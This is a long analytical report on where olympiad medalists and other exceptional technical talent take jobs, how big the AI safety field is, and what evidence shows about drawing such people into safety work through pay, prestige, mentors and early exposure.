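# Where exceptional technical talent goes, and what steers it toward AI safety

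## The question, the terms and how career choices are studied

Every year a few thousand young people show unusual ability in mathematics, computing or physics. Some win medals at international school olympiads, and others publish research while still students. Most could enter any of several well-paid or well-regarded occupations, including university research, finance, software and artificial intelligence (AI). Those who go into AI can help to build more capable systems, or they can work in AI safety, the field that tries to keep such systems from causing serious harm. Where these people end up, and why they choose one kind of work over the other, is both a question for labour economics and a practical one for anyone who wants to hire them.

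This report uses "exceptional technical talent" loosely to mean people in roughly the top fraction of a percent on some early or professional measure of technical ability. Different measures pick out different people, since olympiad medals go to students of about seventeen for solving hard set problems in a few hours, while research prizes go to people who have spent years on problems they identified themselves.

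The usual explanations for what these people choose are pay, prestige, mentors, early exposure to an idea, or programmes set up to draw them in. Such programmes are the main tool of field-building, the organised effort to bring people into a field and keep them there through courses, fellowships, camps, grants and events.

### Why a few people might matter

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a career advice organisation, puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. In a field that small, a handful of arrivals could make a real difference if output is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce far more than the typical member. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers where the top 20 produce a quarter of the useful work, each of the 20 produces 1.25% of the total, about sixteen times as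 much as each of the other 980, who produce a little under 0.08% each.

80,000 Hours thinks that talent often follows this pattern. It adds that some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. The best candidate may then be much better than the second best, and the employer may struggle to hire anyone.

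It is less clear how far this supports focusing on the very top of the ability range. 80,000 Hours has an interest in recruitment, and productivity in safety research is hard to measure because citations reflect fame and access to computing power as well as skill. The ability in short supply may also differ from the one olympiads test. IAPS, an AI policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

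### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work is research and engineering aimed mainly at making AI systems able to do more, and safety work is research and engineering aimed mainly at keeping them from causing serious harm. Training a larger model is capabilities work, while looking for ways to stop a model from deceiving its operators is safety work. Both definitions depend on the aims of the people running a project rather than on its effects. Many projects have both aims, or have one aim but affect both capabilities and safety.

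Interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained network, is a fairly mild case. It includes, for example, finding which patterns of internal activity correspond to which concepts. A researcher who hopes to catch a model concealing something clearly has a safety aim. An engineer might use the same findings to see why the model fails at long calculations and fix the fault. If we classify work by its aim, the researcher's project is still safety work, even if its largest effect turns out to be making models better at calculation.

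Training from human feedback is harder to classify as safety or capabilities work. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Researchers with an interest in safety helped develop the technique to give systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. It also turned raw text predictors into assistants that people would pay for. Using it to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests is safety work, while using it to raise the chatbot's programming scores is capabilities work, even though the code is nearly the same.

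Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. A bad result gives a company or a government grounds to hold back a release. But developers can also treat a hard test as a target. For example, officials may use a public test of how long a model can work unsupervised as a warning, while companies compete for the top score on it.

Some critics think the field of AI safety has done more harm than good so far, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. 80,000 Hours mentions this view but does not share it. If we define safety work by its aim, the two sides can agree on who does it while disagreeing about its value. But we then can't assume that a gifted person's move from capabilities to safety is beneficial. Showing that requires a separate argument about what the person's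 work would do in each field.

### How many people there are

The usual way to estimate the size of the AI safety field is to list the organisations that say they work on AI safety, estimate each one's full-time staff from its team page, professional profiles and published output, and add up the results. For September 2025, this method gives about 600 people in technical work and about 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The total includes some staff of broad institutes who work on other subjects. It leaves out university researchers who work on safety problems without using the label, which is probably the larger error.

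A figure for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, also suggests that the count of 1,100 is too low. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field had 1,100 members, about nine in ten would have come through BlueDot, which is hard to believe. Either "AI safety role" has a broader meaning in BlueDot's figure, or the field is considerably larger than the total obtained by adding up organisations.

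Counts inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are even rougher. *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reports the column's count of roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. OpenAI has about 200 of the 373 and xAI two or three, which leaves some 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. This is a columnist's tally, and it comes without a definition of a safety role. The commentary notes that alignment research (work on making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), content moderation and policy are different jobs.

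The missing definition makes a large difference. The September 2025 total, summed across organisations, includes only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, while Olson's tally six months later includes about 200. Hiring might explain a little of that gap, but most of it must come from differences in who was counted.

The total of 11,000 should be read as carefully as the 373, because most people at a frontier lab do not do AI research. Fortune (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report, based on two unnamed people, that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, with most of the new hires in product development, engineering, research and sales. Job openings give some idea of the mix of roles, and Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted those at the leading labs in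 early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both, with 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year before.

Vacancies are a poor guide to the makeup of existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing may lead to ten hires or to none, and the research share is probably higher among current employees than among openings, since the growth in sales is recent. If 7% of OpenAI's 4,500 employees were researchers, there would be 315 of them, and 200 safety staff would be a large group by comparison. But that comparison overstates the relative size of the safety staff, because many engineers outside the research teams also do capabilities work and some of the 200 may be moderators or policy staff. The ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff must be higher than 3.4%, but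 public figures do not show how much higher.

The available estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Somewhere between one thousand and a few thousand people work full time on AI safety, including a few hundred inside the frontier labs if safety work is defined generously. 80,000 Hours adds that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both staff and money.

### A model of one decision

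Economists often describe the choice between jobs as a comparison of scores. In a simple version, a person gives each offer the score

score = a × ln(pay) + b × prestige + c × fit + d × moral concern

and takes the offer with the highest one. Pay is yearly pay, and ln is the natural logarithm. Prestige is the regard in which people whose opinion matters to the person hold the job. Fit is how well the work suits the person's skills and tastes, and moral concern is how good or bad the person expects its effects to be. The weights a, b, c and d differ from person to person. The logarithm builds in an assumption that equal percentage rises matter equally, so that going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much to the score as going from $500,000 to $1 million.

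Suppose a frontier lab offers somebody $1 million a year for capabilities work and a nonprofit offers $300,000 for safety work. The higher figure is not fanciful, since, as 80,000 Hours notes, AI firms can pay employees millions of dollars and safety organisations cannot match them. With a = 1, the lab's lead on pay is

ln(1,000,000) − ln(300,000) = ln(3.33) ≈ 1.20.

The recruit chooses the nonprofit only if its prestige, fit and moral terms together exceed the lab's by more than 1.20. A doubling of pay is worth 0.69 on this scale, so that gap is equivalent to about one and three-quarter doublings. Suppose the lab is ahead by 0.3 on prestige and the nonprofit by 0.4 on fit. Moral concern must then favour the nonprofit by more than 1.10. If prestige and fit were equal, a moral difference of 1.10 would be just enough for the recruit to accept a third of the pay. For a person who cares half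 as much about money (a = 0.5), the lab's lead on pay shrinks to 0.60 and the moral term needs to exceed only 0.50.

The same calculation can be reversed to find the nonprofit salary at which a person would be indifferent between the two jobs. If the nonprofit's advantages apart from pay add up to 0.5, and a = 1, that salary is $1 million ÷ e^0.5, or about $607,000. The $393,000 difference is a compensating differential, the pay that a person gives up for a job with other attractions (or demands for a job with drawbacks). At $300,000, the nonprofit is $307,000 short, and could close the gap by raising pay or by making the job more admired or more interesting.

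The logarithm is the easiest part to dispute. Perhaps pay matters a great deal until it covers a house and a family and not much after that, in which case $300,000 is already enough and the gap should count for less than 1.20. The gap should count for more if someone plans to give most of the money away and values the last dollar as highly as the first. Moral concern can also favour the lab, since a researcher may expect capable AI to speed up medicine, or may believe that the lab will fill the post anyway and that someone careful should have it. The terms are not independent either, because high pay is itself a source of prestige. It is also hard to infer the weights from one decision. If a person turns down $1 million, an observer learns that the other terms together outweighed the pay gap, but not whether the deciding factor was principle or a dislike of the lab's office.

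### What has to happen before the decision

The model starts with two offers on the table. Many able people never get that far, because they never hear of the field, or never think of it as something for them, or apply and get nothing. A chain of shares covers what the model leaves out:

share entering safety = share who hear of it × share who consider it × share offered a post × share who stay

Each share is a fraction of the people who completed the previous step. "Considering" means looking seriously enough to apply. "Staying" means accepting the offer and still being in the field some years later, so the comparison of scores mostly affects that last share. The example below uses invented numbers for a group of 10,000 exceptionally able students.

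| Case | Hear | Consider | Offered a post | Stay | Enter, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 70 |
| Everyone hears | 100% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 140 |
| Hardly any posts | 50% | 20% | 1% | 70% | 7 |
| Hardly any posts, everyone hears | 100% | 20% | 1% | 70% | 14 |

Doubling the share who hear of the field always doubles the final number of people. But when only 1% of applicants get an offer, a publicity campaign that reaches all 10,000 students adds seven people, while raising the offer rate back to 10% instead would add 63. Similarly, a higher salary may persuade more people to accept and stay, but it adds very few people if almost nobody has heard of the job.

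Multiplying the shares can also mislead, because one share may depend on another. Initially, 1,000 students consider the field and 100 get an offer. If there are only 100 posts, letting everyone hear of the field doubles the applicants to 2,000, halves the offer rate to 5%, and leaves the number who enter at 70. The larger pool may still help if employers can choose better people from it. With heavy-tailed output, that could be worth more than extra entrants, depending on how well employers can recognise the best applicants.

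There is some reason to think that a shortage of posts is the bottleneck in research. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with only around 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. Two thousand trainees is a lot for a field with perhaps 600 known technical staff, especially one short of senior people to supervise them. Some will go on to a second fellowship or return to a degree, so fewer will look for a permanent post, but that number would have to be far smaller to match the openings.

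### Telling causes from coincidences

The model and the chain set out possible causes. To find out whether a mentor, a salary or a summer camp changed where somebody went, a researcher has to account for the fact that people are not assigned to them at random.

A selection effect is a difference that comes from who enters a group or answers a survey, rather than from what happened to them there. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, asked several hundred people already working in the field what had shaped their choice of career. More than 60% named a particular field-building project among the main influences. 80,000 Hours treats this as evidence that field-building works. It is some evidence, but the survey reached only people who had joined the field, so it missed those who took the same courses and chose other work, and those whom a bad introduction put off. The figure could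 be the same whether a project converted half of its participants or one in a hundred.

A counterfactual is what a person would have done without the influence in question. 80,000 Hours uses one to estimate the effect of BlueDot's courses. It supposes that the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 participants now in safety roles around 10% more likely to join the field, and concludes that BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is sound, since 1,000 entrants with the courses would have been about 909 without them (1,000 ÷ 1.1), a difference of 91. But the 10% is an assumption, and the result depends on it. At 1% the courses would account for about ten careers, and if they had doubled everyone's chances they would account for 500. Only a comparison with similar people who did not take the courses could narrow that range, and such people are hard to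 find because anyone who signs up for a course on AI safety was probably already interested in it.

In a natural experiment, an outside event creates a comparison by changing some people's circumstances and not others', nearly as a lottery would. Imagine that a mathematics camp with sessions on AI safety admits 100 students, but 50 of them cannot get visas because a consulate closes for the summer. Ten years later, 12% of those who attended work in AI safety, compared with 8% of those who stayed home. The 8% is an estimate of the counterfactual, so the camp's estimated effect is four percentage points. For this to be right, the closure must have affected students regardless of their interest in AI. If the consulate served countries with few AI employers, the students who stayed home would have been less likely to enter the field anyway, and the estimate would be too high.

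Even a clean event may provide little evidence when the group is small. In the example, 12% and 8% of 50 students are six and four people, and a difference of two could easily be chance. Studies of exceptional talent regularly have this problem because there are so few people to study.

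## International olympiad medalists: where they went to work

Olympiad contestants are among the easiest gifted people to follow over a career, because the organisers publish their names and scores. The oldest of these contests, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), began in 1959 and now draws teams of up to six secondary-school students from over 100 countries. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems in geometry, number theory, algebra or combinatorics. A perfect score is 42 points, and roughly half of the contestants win a gold, silver or bronze medal. There are similar contests in physics, chemistry, biology and computing (the International Olympiad in Informatics, or IOI).

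### Scores and later research

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They used the IMO score as a measure of talent, meaning a teenager's ability to solve problems, whether inborn or learned. They looked up each person in a register of mathematics doctorates and a database of mathematics papers, and counted publications and citations up to 2015. About 22% of the contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics, around a third of them at one of the top ten departments.

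Among olympiad contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The average score was 16, so a contestant with 36 points was about 20 percentage points more likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than the average contestant.

This is only partly because high scorers more often become mathematicians. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), a longer working-paper version of the study, looked separately at the roughly one thousand contestants who had a mathematics doctorate. Among them, each extra point still went with about 2% more publications. The paper also compared medalists with some 89,000 people who took mathematics doctorates between 1990 and 2010. Gold medalists with a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win the Fields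 Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten departments. That multiple rests on about five winners among 145 gold medalists, so the exact figure is unreliable. The gap is also large for a more common honour, an invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Only 0.4% of all the doctorate holders received one, while gold medalists were about eight percentage points more likely to be invited than otherwise similar graduates.

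### Does the medal itself help?

High scorers might have successful careers because they are able. But the medal itself might also contribute to their success, by impressing universities or by giving a teenager the confidence to continue.

The medal cutoffs provide a natural experiment that can separate the effect of a medal from that of ability. In 2000, for example, contestants with 30 points won gold and those with 29 won silver. A one-point gap is weak evidence of a difference in ability, but only the contestants with 30 can write "IMO gold medalist" on a CV. Contestants also can't aim for the cutoff, because nobody knows where it will fall when they sit the papers.

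Agarwal and Gaulé studied contestants who scored within eight to ten points of a gold, silver or bronze cutoff, pooling the three cutoffs. They fitted one line relating score to later outcomes below the cutoff and another above it. If the better medal helped, outcomes should jump at the cutoff. About 28% of these contestants earned a mathematics doctorate, and the estimated jump in the chance of earning one was 1.4 percentage points. The jumps in publications and citations were also close to zero.

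These estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the 1.4 points is 2.5, which gives a 95% range from about −3.5 to +6.3. The data are consistent with a medal having no effect, but also with it raising the doctorate rate from 28% to 34%. Two further results favour the ability explanation. An honourable mention, which goes to contestants who miss a medal but solve one problem perfectly, had no visible effect either. And among gold medalists, who all have the same credential, those who scored more points went on to do more mathematics.

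Evan Chen, an American olympiad coach, was surprised by the result, since gold sounds so much better than silver. But the study measured only outcomes in academic mathematics, where doctoral admissions committees can also look at four years of university work, which may make the result less surprising. A recruiter reading many CVs from twenty-one-year-olds might well care more about the medal's colour, but the study has no data on recruiters. It also compares only people who reached the IMO, so it can't show how reaching it affects a career. And it tests the effect of a candidate's prestige, not an employer's, so someone whose gold medal did not change their career might still choose an employer because friends admire it.

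### Equal scores, unequal careers

IMO scores leave a lot unexplained about contestants' later careers, including a large difference between countries. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants with the same score from the same year and found that those from low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics doctorate, about the difference that 15 IMO points would make.

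The two percentages are a little too high. They come from reading the coefficients of a regression on logarithms, −0.337 and −0.560, directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small effects. The exact conversion gives falls of about 29% and 43%. These figures are also approximate, because many contestants published nothing and the study had to add one to everyone's count before taking logarithms.

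Most of the gap appears before contestants write any papers. In the 2018 version, contestants from low-income countries were about as likely as others to take a doctorate abroad, but 15 percentage points less likely to take one at home. Countries that produce little mathematics also had fewer contestants taking doctorates at home. This suggests a shortage of good places to study, though the authors don't claim to have identified the cause. Perhaps families with less money also push their children towards jobs that pay sooner. Contestants from poorer countries were less likely to have competed in more than one year, which suggests they had less training, if anything. That is evidence against the explanation that poorer countries train their teams harder, so that the same score reflects less ability.

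Yuret (2024), in *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, partly disagrees. He searched for 2,785 medalists from 1986 to 2005 and found that their chance of becoming academic mathematicians did not depend on their home country's income, although among those who did, medalists from richer countries performed better. The studies cover different years, which may explain part of the disagreement. In Agarwal and Gaulé's data, the publication gap for low-income countries was less than half as large for 1990s competitors as for 1980s competitors, but the gap in doctorates among gold medalists did not narrow.

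Where medalists move may also affect how productive they become. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (2021), a follow-up to *Invisible Geniuses*, found that medalists who migrated to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who migrated elsewhere, even after allowing for their scores as teenagers. Some of that difference must be a selection effect, because American universities choose whom they admit. The study also identifies the cost of studying abroad as a main obstacle for medalists from developing countries. For this group, the main constraint often seems to be getting a place at all, rather than choosing between two good offers.

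### Other subjects and other contests

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) extended the work to five subjects, with a database of 37,244 people from 141 countries who competed in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics or biology between 1959 and 2022. Tracing all their careers would have taken too long, so the authors traced the top 100 scorers in each subject from 2000. Of these 500 people, 58% earned a doctorate, compared with about 1% of the population in rich countries. The share was 65% or 66% in mathematics, physics and chemistry, 48% in biology and 46% in informatics. The informatics figure may be low because good programmers can get interesting, well-paid jobs without a doctorate.

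To measure exceptional success, the researchers listed 126 major scientific awards and matched the 2,125 people who had won at least one between 2010 and 2023 against the olympiad records. One in 56 IMO gold medalists had won one of these awards, compared with one in 862 undergraduate alumni of Caltech, the best of the ten universities they examined. Only about 380 of the contestants from 1981 to 2000 won gold, so that rate implies a small number of award winners. Medals in other subjects predicted less. Informatics medalists won awards at a fairly high rate, but biology medalists won none and chemistry medalists hardly any.

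American contests show a similar pattern. In *Hard Problems*, Lyu (2025) traced 172 award winners from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the contest from which the United States picks its IMO team. About half had doctorates in mathematics or a related field, and 43% became professors. Lyu also matched 783 award winners from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with doctoral theses and National Science Foundation grants. Of the 73 who had finished in the top five, 78% had a doctorate and 45% had won a grant. Of the 494 who only ever received an honourable mention, 52% had a doctorate and 15% had won a grant. Lyu reports no significant pattern by rank, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Chance would rarely produce such large gaps between groups of this size, though the figures for the ranks in between do not rise consistently with rank.

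### Where medalists work

A study that relies on doctorates and prizes will miss most people who went into industry, so Agarwal and Gaulé also searched the web for the current jobs of the 2,272 medalists in their sample. They found 24% in academic mathematics, 13% elsewhere in academia, 9% in information technology and 5% in finance. They found no online profile for 46%.

Academics are 37% of all the medalists but about two thirds of those with an online profile, because universities put their staff online and many companies don't. Each extra IMO point also lowered the chance of having no profile by about 0.9 percentage points, and medalists from low-income countries were nine percentage points more likely to have none. Any survey of medalists' careers that relies on web searches will therefore tend to overstate how well medalists do.

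The largest such survey is by Deedy Das, an investor at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, who posted it on X in April 2026. *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* (听雨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, reports that Das wrote a program to search for about 18,000 people who had won medals in mathematics, informatics or physics over 25 years, and found about half of them. Of those who had finished their studies, 36% were in academia, 22% in software and technology, 12% in quantitative finance (trading with mathematical models) and 26% in other work, and 5% were founders of companies, according to the English summary reposted in *世界上最聪明的孩子长大后都做了些什么* (美国创业者, 2026).

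| Group | Academia | Software or IT | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO medalists 1981–2000, including those not found | 37% | 9% | 5% |
| The same medalists, only those found | 67% | 17% | 8% |
| Das: medalists in three subjects over 25 years, graduates found | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| Chinese IMO team members 2006–2016 | 47% | 12% | 16% |

Das's academic share is much lower than the 67% among the earlier medalists with a profile. Part of the difference must come from the sample, which includes informatics medalists and many younger people. His search may also have been better at finding people in industry. But some of the change is probably real. In *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up*, the newsletter writer xquant traced IMO gold medalists from 1997 to 2017 and found that 75% to 95% of those from the late 1990s went on to doctorates, compared with 60% to 80%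 of those from the early 2010s. There are only about forty gold medals a year, so the share varies from year to year, but a fall of some 15 points over several years is more than noise. xquant guesses that jobs in technology and finance have improved, but offers no direct evidence for it. Medalists who already studied in the United States were just as likely to take doctorates, which counts against the explanation that medalists once took them mainly as a way into the country.

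Half of Das's sample is untraced, which is a serious problem. Kareem Carr, a researcher quoted in the QbitAI article, objected that successful people are easier to find online. Das agreed but thought this would not change the direction of his conclusions. That seems right for his claim that medalists are much more likely than other people to found large companies. It is less clear for the career shares, because the missing medalists could have a quite different mix of jobs. Das said that he found Chinese names very hard to trace, which leaves a gap in the data for China, the most successful IMO country. He also has an interest in the subject, and *Deedy Das*, a profile page from the business school INSEAD, lists him as co-leader of a $100 million fund with Anthropic that invests in start-ups.

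A smaller survey by a user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu fills part of the gap in the Chinese data. It traced the 43 Chinese and 38 American IMO team members from 2006 to 2016, and its results appear in the same QbitAI article. Of the Chinese members, 39 took doctorates. Twenty now work in academia, seven in quantitative funds and five in technology companies. All the Chinese members who went into finance did a doctorate first. Americans who left academia tended to go straight from a bachelor's degree to a technology or finance company.

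Das found 38 medalists at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic. If he traced about 9,000 of the 18,000 medalists, the two labs together employ about 0.6% of those he traced (0.4% at OpenAI and 0.2% at Anthropic). The share of all 18,000 would be about 0.3% if none of the untraced medalists worked at either lab, but it could be above 0.6% if many of the Chinese medalists he missed are there. Google alone employed 6% of the people he traced, around ten times as many as the two labs together, and quantitative finance employed 12%.

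But the labs are small and young. OpenAI ranked fifth among all employers in Das's data with 38 medalists, almost 1% of its roughly 4,500 staff. Jane Street, a trading firm, ranked third with 47. In a 2025 update, xquant put OpenAI among the top four employers of IMO gold medalists and noted that it was by far the newest of the four. xquant has since written that Das's survey is better than xquant's in nearly every way, though Das's doesn't break the data down by year and so doesn't show how fast the labs' share is growing.

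### How they chose

None of these surveys covered people's reasons for their career choices. Jung and Lee (2022) asked about them in interviews with 15 former Australian IMO contestants aged 24 to 46, reported in *What are the educational and career experiences of former Australian Olympians*. Five worked in academia, five in technology, three in medicine and two in finance.

Interest came first in most accounts. Several who studied mathematics said they had hardly made a decision, because they were good at it and enjoyed it. The contestants also mentioned income, career prospects, stability and prestige. People who had left research, or never started, talked more about doubting their mathematical ability and about the years of effort before an academic career brings rewards. They wanted work with quick, visible results for other people, whereas the academics were content to add to knowledge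 that might become useful much later.

Mentors and peers had the most influence early on. The olympiad programme introduced contestants to outstanding mathematicians and to students like themselves, and Jung and Lee think this was pivotal in the contestants' choice to study mathematics at university. They also describe people with doctorates as going on to academic careers, but in their own table, two of the seven contestants with a mathematics doctorate worked in technology.

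Fifteen people from one country can't show how common any of these reasons is, and people tend to make their past choices sound more orderly than they were. Still, the role of self-doubt fits other accounts. All 24 students in the American training group were exceptional by IMO standards, but the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) recalls in *1980 Math Olympiad Program* that he was probably about the 20th best of them. He feels lucky to have learned at fifteen that others were better at this than he was, rather than reaching a dead end later.

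Peers also decide what counts as success. *Against the Research vs Olympiads Mantra* (Chen, 2016) describes a culture among alumni of the American training camp, up to about 2010, that treated mathematical research as the "right and virtuous path" and going into software or finance as defection. Chen thought this attitude unfair, and if xquant's figures are a guide, it has also weakened somewhat. Trading firms now sponsor many olympiads and hand out T-shirts there, so a contestant may meet a future employer before meeting a research mathematician.

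### What employers' names leave out

These datasets record where medalists work but not what they do there. Das counts an OpenAI engineer who makes models better at mathematics the same as a colleague who tests whether models deceive their users. Safety researchers at universities are among the 36% in academia, and those at nonprofits are probably among the 26% in other work. So the data cannot show how many medalists do safety work, or whether medalists are more or less drawn to it than other people.

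If medalists at the two labs were as likely as other staff to work on safety, roughly two of the 53 would do so, based on Olson's figure of 3.4%. The real number could be several times higher, because medalists probably cluster in research teams, where safety work is more common.

Better data would not be hard to collect, at least for people who publish. Somebody could match the public names of medalists against public author lists of safety papers, staff pages of safety organisations and participant lists of some fellowships, taking extra care with Chinese names. For people at the labs, job titles and team names would help, though the labs don't publish everything their staff write. It would be better still to ask medalists about the main aim of their current project and the offers they turned down, since those offers show what they were choosing between.

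Even a complete count would not show the causes. Researchers could reuse the medal-cutoff method to study them. If an AI safety summer camp ranks its applicants and admits the top 50, those who narrowly missed admission are a good comparison group for those who narrowly got in. A single camp would provide too few people, but ten years of camps might provide enough.

### Whether to recruit from this group

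If output in safety research is heavy-tailed, it is worth looking for recruits among olympiad medalists, who win major prizes at many times the rate of graduates from the best universities. They are also easy to find, because there are only about 1,000 a year across the main olympiads, their names are public, and many end up on a few campuses. By xquant's count, about half of recent IMO gold medalists have gone to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, up from none in 1995.

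Employers may also have neglected medalists in the past. In *Are successes at the IMO a reliable and objective measure*, an early forum discussion about recruiting medalists for AI safety, one gold medalist said that nobody had contacted him about his medal in twenty years. That is a single case, and trading firms and safety organisations have both since tried to recruit olympiad students.

The main objection is that contests test the wrong thing. A contestant has an hour and a half per problem and knows that each one has a short solution. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, told IMO contestants in 2001 that professional mathematics differs from contest problems mainly in scale and novelty, according to *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*. Researchers also have to choose their own problems, which could be harder in AI safety because people still disagree about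 which problems are central.

The evidence against this objection is fairly strong for mathematics. Contest scores predict research even among people who reached the IMO, and points on the hardest problems predict it better than points on the easier ones. We would expect the reverse if contests mainly rewarded speed on routine problems. Of the 26 Fields Medals awarded from 1994 to 2018, 14 went to former IMO medalists, and the IMO (2026) counts two more, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, among the four 2026 winners.

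However, the score explained only around 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations in Agarwal and Gaulé's sample. That figure understates the value of contest ability in general, because everyone in the sample already had a great deal of it. Still, an employer who prefers a gold medalist to a silver medalist because of the medal is using weak evidence. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, 95% of the major science prizes went to people who had never competed in an olympiad. Many of them could not have competed because of their age or where they lived, so this is not a fair test of the contests, but a search confined to medalists would still miss many good researchers.

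Women have historically made up less than 10% of IMO contestants, and adding a contest for girls does not fully solve this. *Career Paths of European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) Medalists* (Yuret, 2026) matched medalists from that contest with male IMO contestants and found that the girls were less likely to study mathematics, complete a doctorate or publish. These differences were no longer statistically significant among the girls who had also competed at the IMO, though that could be due to the smaller sample alone.

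It is also uncertain whether success in mathematics carries over to safety research. IMO contestants have won 11 major prizes outside mathematics, more than either informatics or physics contestants have won in all fields, so their ability seems to be of some general use. But much safety work is running experiments on large models, which takes engineering and patience with messy results, and no study has compared medalists with other researchers at it. In 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO problems, enough for gold. Contest skill is now much less scarce, which weakens the case for medalists insofar as it rests on that skill itself rather than on the broader ability it may indicate.

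The larger gap in the evidence may be about motivation. A medal shows that a teenager was willing to work very hard at mathematics, but it is little help in predicting what they will want at thirty. Zhiyu Liu, who got a perfect score at the IMO, turned down a scholarship for further study and spent twelve years as a Buddhist monk. More commonly, a medalist who becomes interested in AI may prefer capabilities work to safety work. Alex Wei, who led the OpenAI project that reached the gold-medal score, has an IOI gold medal, and OpenAI's founding team included at least three former olympiad contestants: Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman.

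A safety organisation can use medals to decide whom to invite to a course or a trial project, and then use the project to decide whom to hire. A few months of research would reveal more about a medalist's judgement than an exam taken at seventeen, and would let the medalist find out whether the work is interesting. The organisation would still have to invite people without medals to learn whether the medalists were any better.

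## Early exposure: the American inventors study, and books and camps for olympiad students

Early contact with people in a field might predict a teenager's later choices better than an olympiad medal does. Since 2012, people worried about AI have acted on that idea by running summer camps for contest students and sending them free books. Nobody seems to have measured whether the camps or books changed anyone's career. The best evidence that early exposure can change careers comes from outside AI, in a study of American inventors and an experiment in French schools.

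### Who becomes an inventor

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2018) matched patents from 1996 to 2014 with federal tax records. The study followed about 1.2 million inventors and traced the younger ones to their parents and the places where they grew up. It counts anyone who applied for or received a patent as an inventor, a much broader group than olympiad medalists.

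Children from rich families are far more likely to become inventors. Of those born between 1980 and 1984, 8.3 per 1,000 from the richest 1% of families became inventors, compared with 0.84 per 1,000 from the poorer half. Part of this income gap could reflect ability. Among pupils in New York City's public schools, maths scores in third grade, at about age eight, accounted for less than a third of the income gap and less than 3% of the gap between boys and girls. The share of the income gap that scores explained rose by about three percentage points with each further year of school. Either some of the difference in ability develops after third grade, or later tests measure ability better.

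Much of the rest could come from exposure, which Bell and colleagues define as contact with inventors in the family or neighbourhood while growing up. Of every 1,000 children with an inventor for a parent, 18 became inventors, nine times the rate for other children. That alone doesn't show that exposure caused the difference, because these children may also inherit an unusual ability to invent.

To separate the effect of exposure from that of inherited ability, the American inventors study used the narrow technology classes into which the patent office sorts inventions. It treated two classes as close if many inventors held patents in both. The classes closest to digital communications, for example, include modulators and oscillators. A child whose father patents in digital communications might inherit a gift for electronics, but that gift would almost certainly help with modulators too.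 If inheritance were the whole explanation, such children would patent about equally often in all the neighbouring classes. Instead, children were most likely to patent in their father's own class, and the rate fell as the classes became more distant.

The same pattern appears across places. About 5.4 per 1,000 children who grew up around San Jose became inventors, and 4.9 around Minneapolis. Children from Silicon Valley tended to invent in computing, while those from Minnesota, which has large manufacturers of medical devices, tended to invent in medicine. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure went with a 28% higher rate of invention. This held among adults living in the same area, so children staying near local employers can't fully explain it. Children who moved to an innovative area young were also more likely to become inventors than those who moved there later.

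Girls were more likely to invent in a given field of technology if they grew up near women who invented in it, but the number of men inventing nearby made no difference. Good schools can't easily explain this, because a good school would help a girl whether the local inventors were men or women.

It is less clear what exposure consists of. The study attributes the effect to information or role models, but a father in digital communications can also arrange a summer job at his firm or explain how to file a patent. Such connections would also lead children to patent in their father's field. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the effect, because a book or a visiting speaker can provide information and perhaps inspiration, but not connections.

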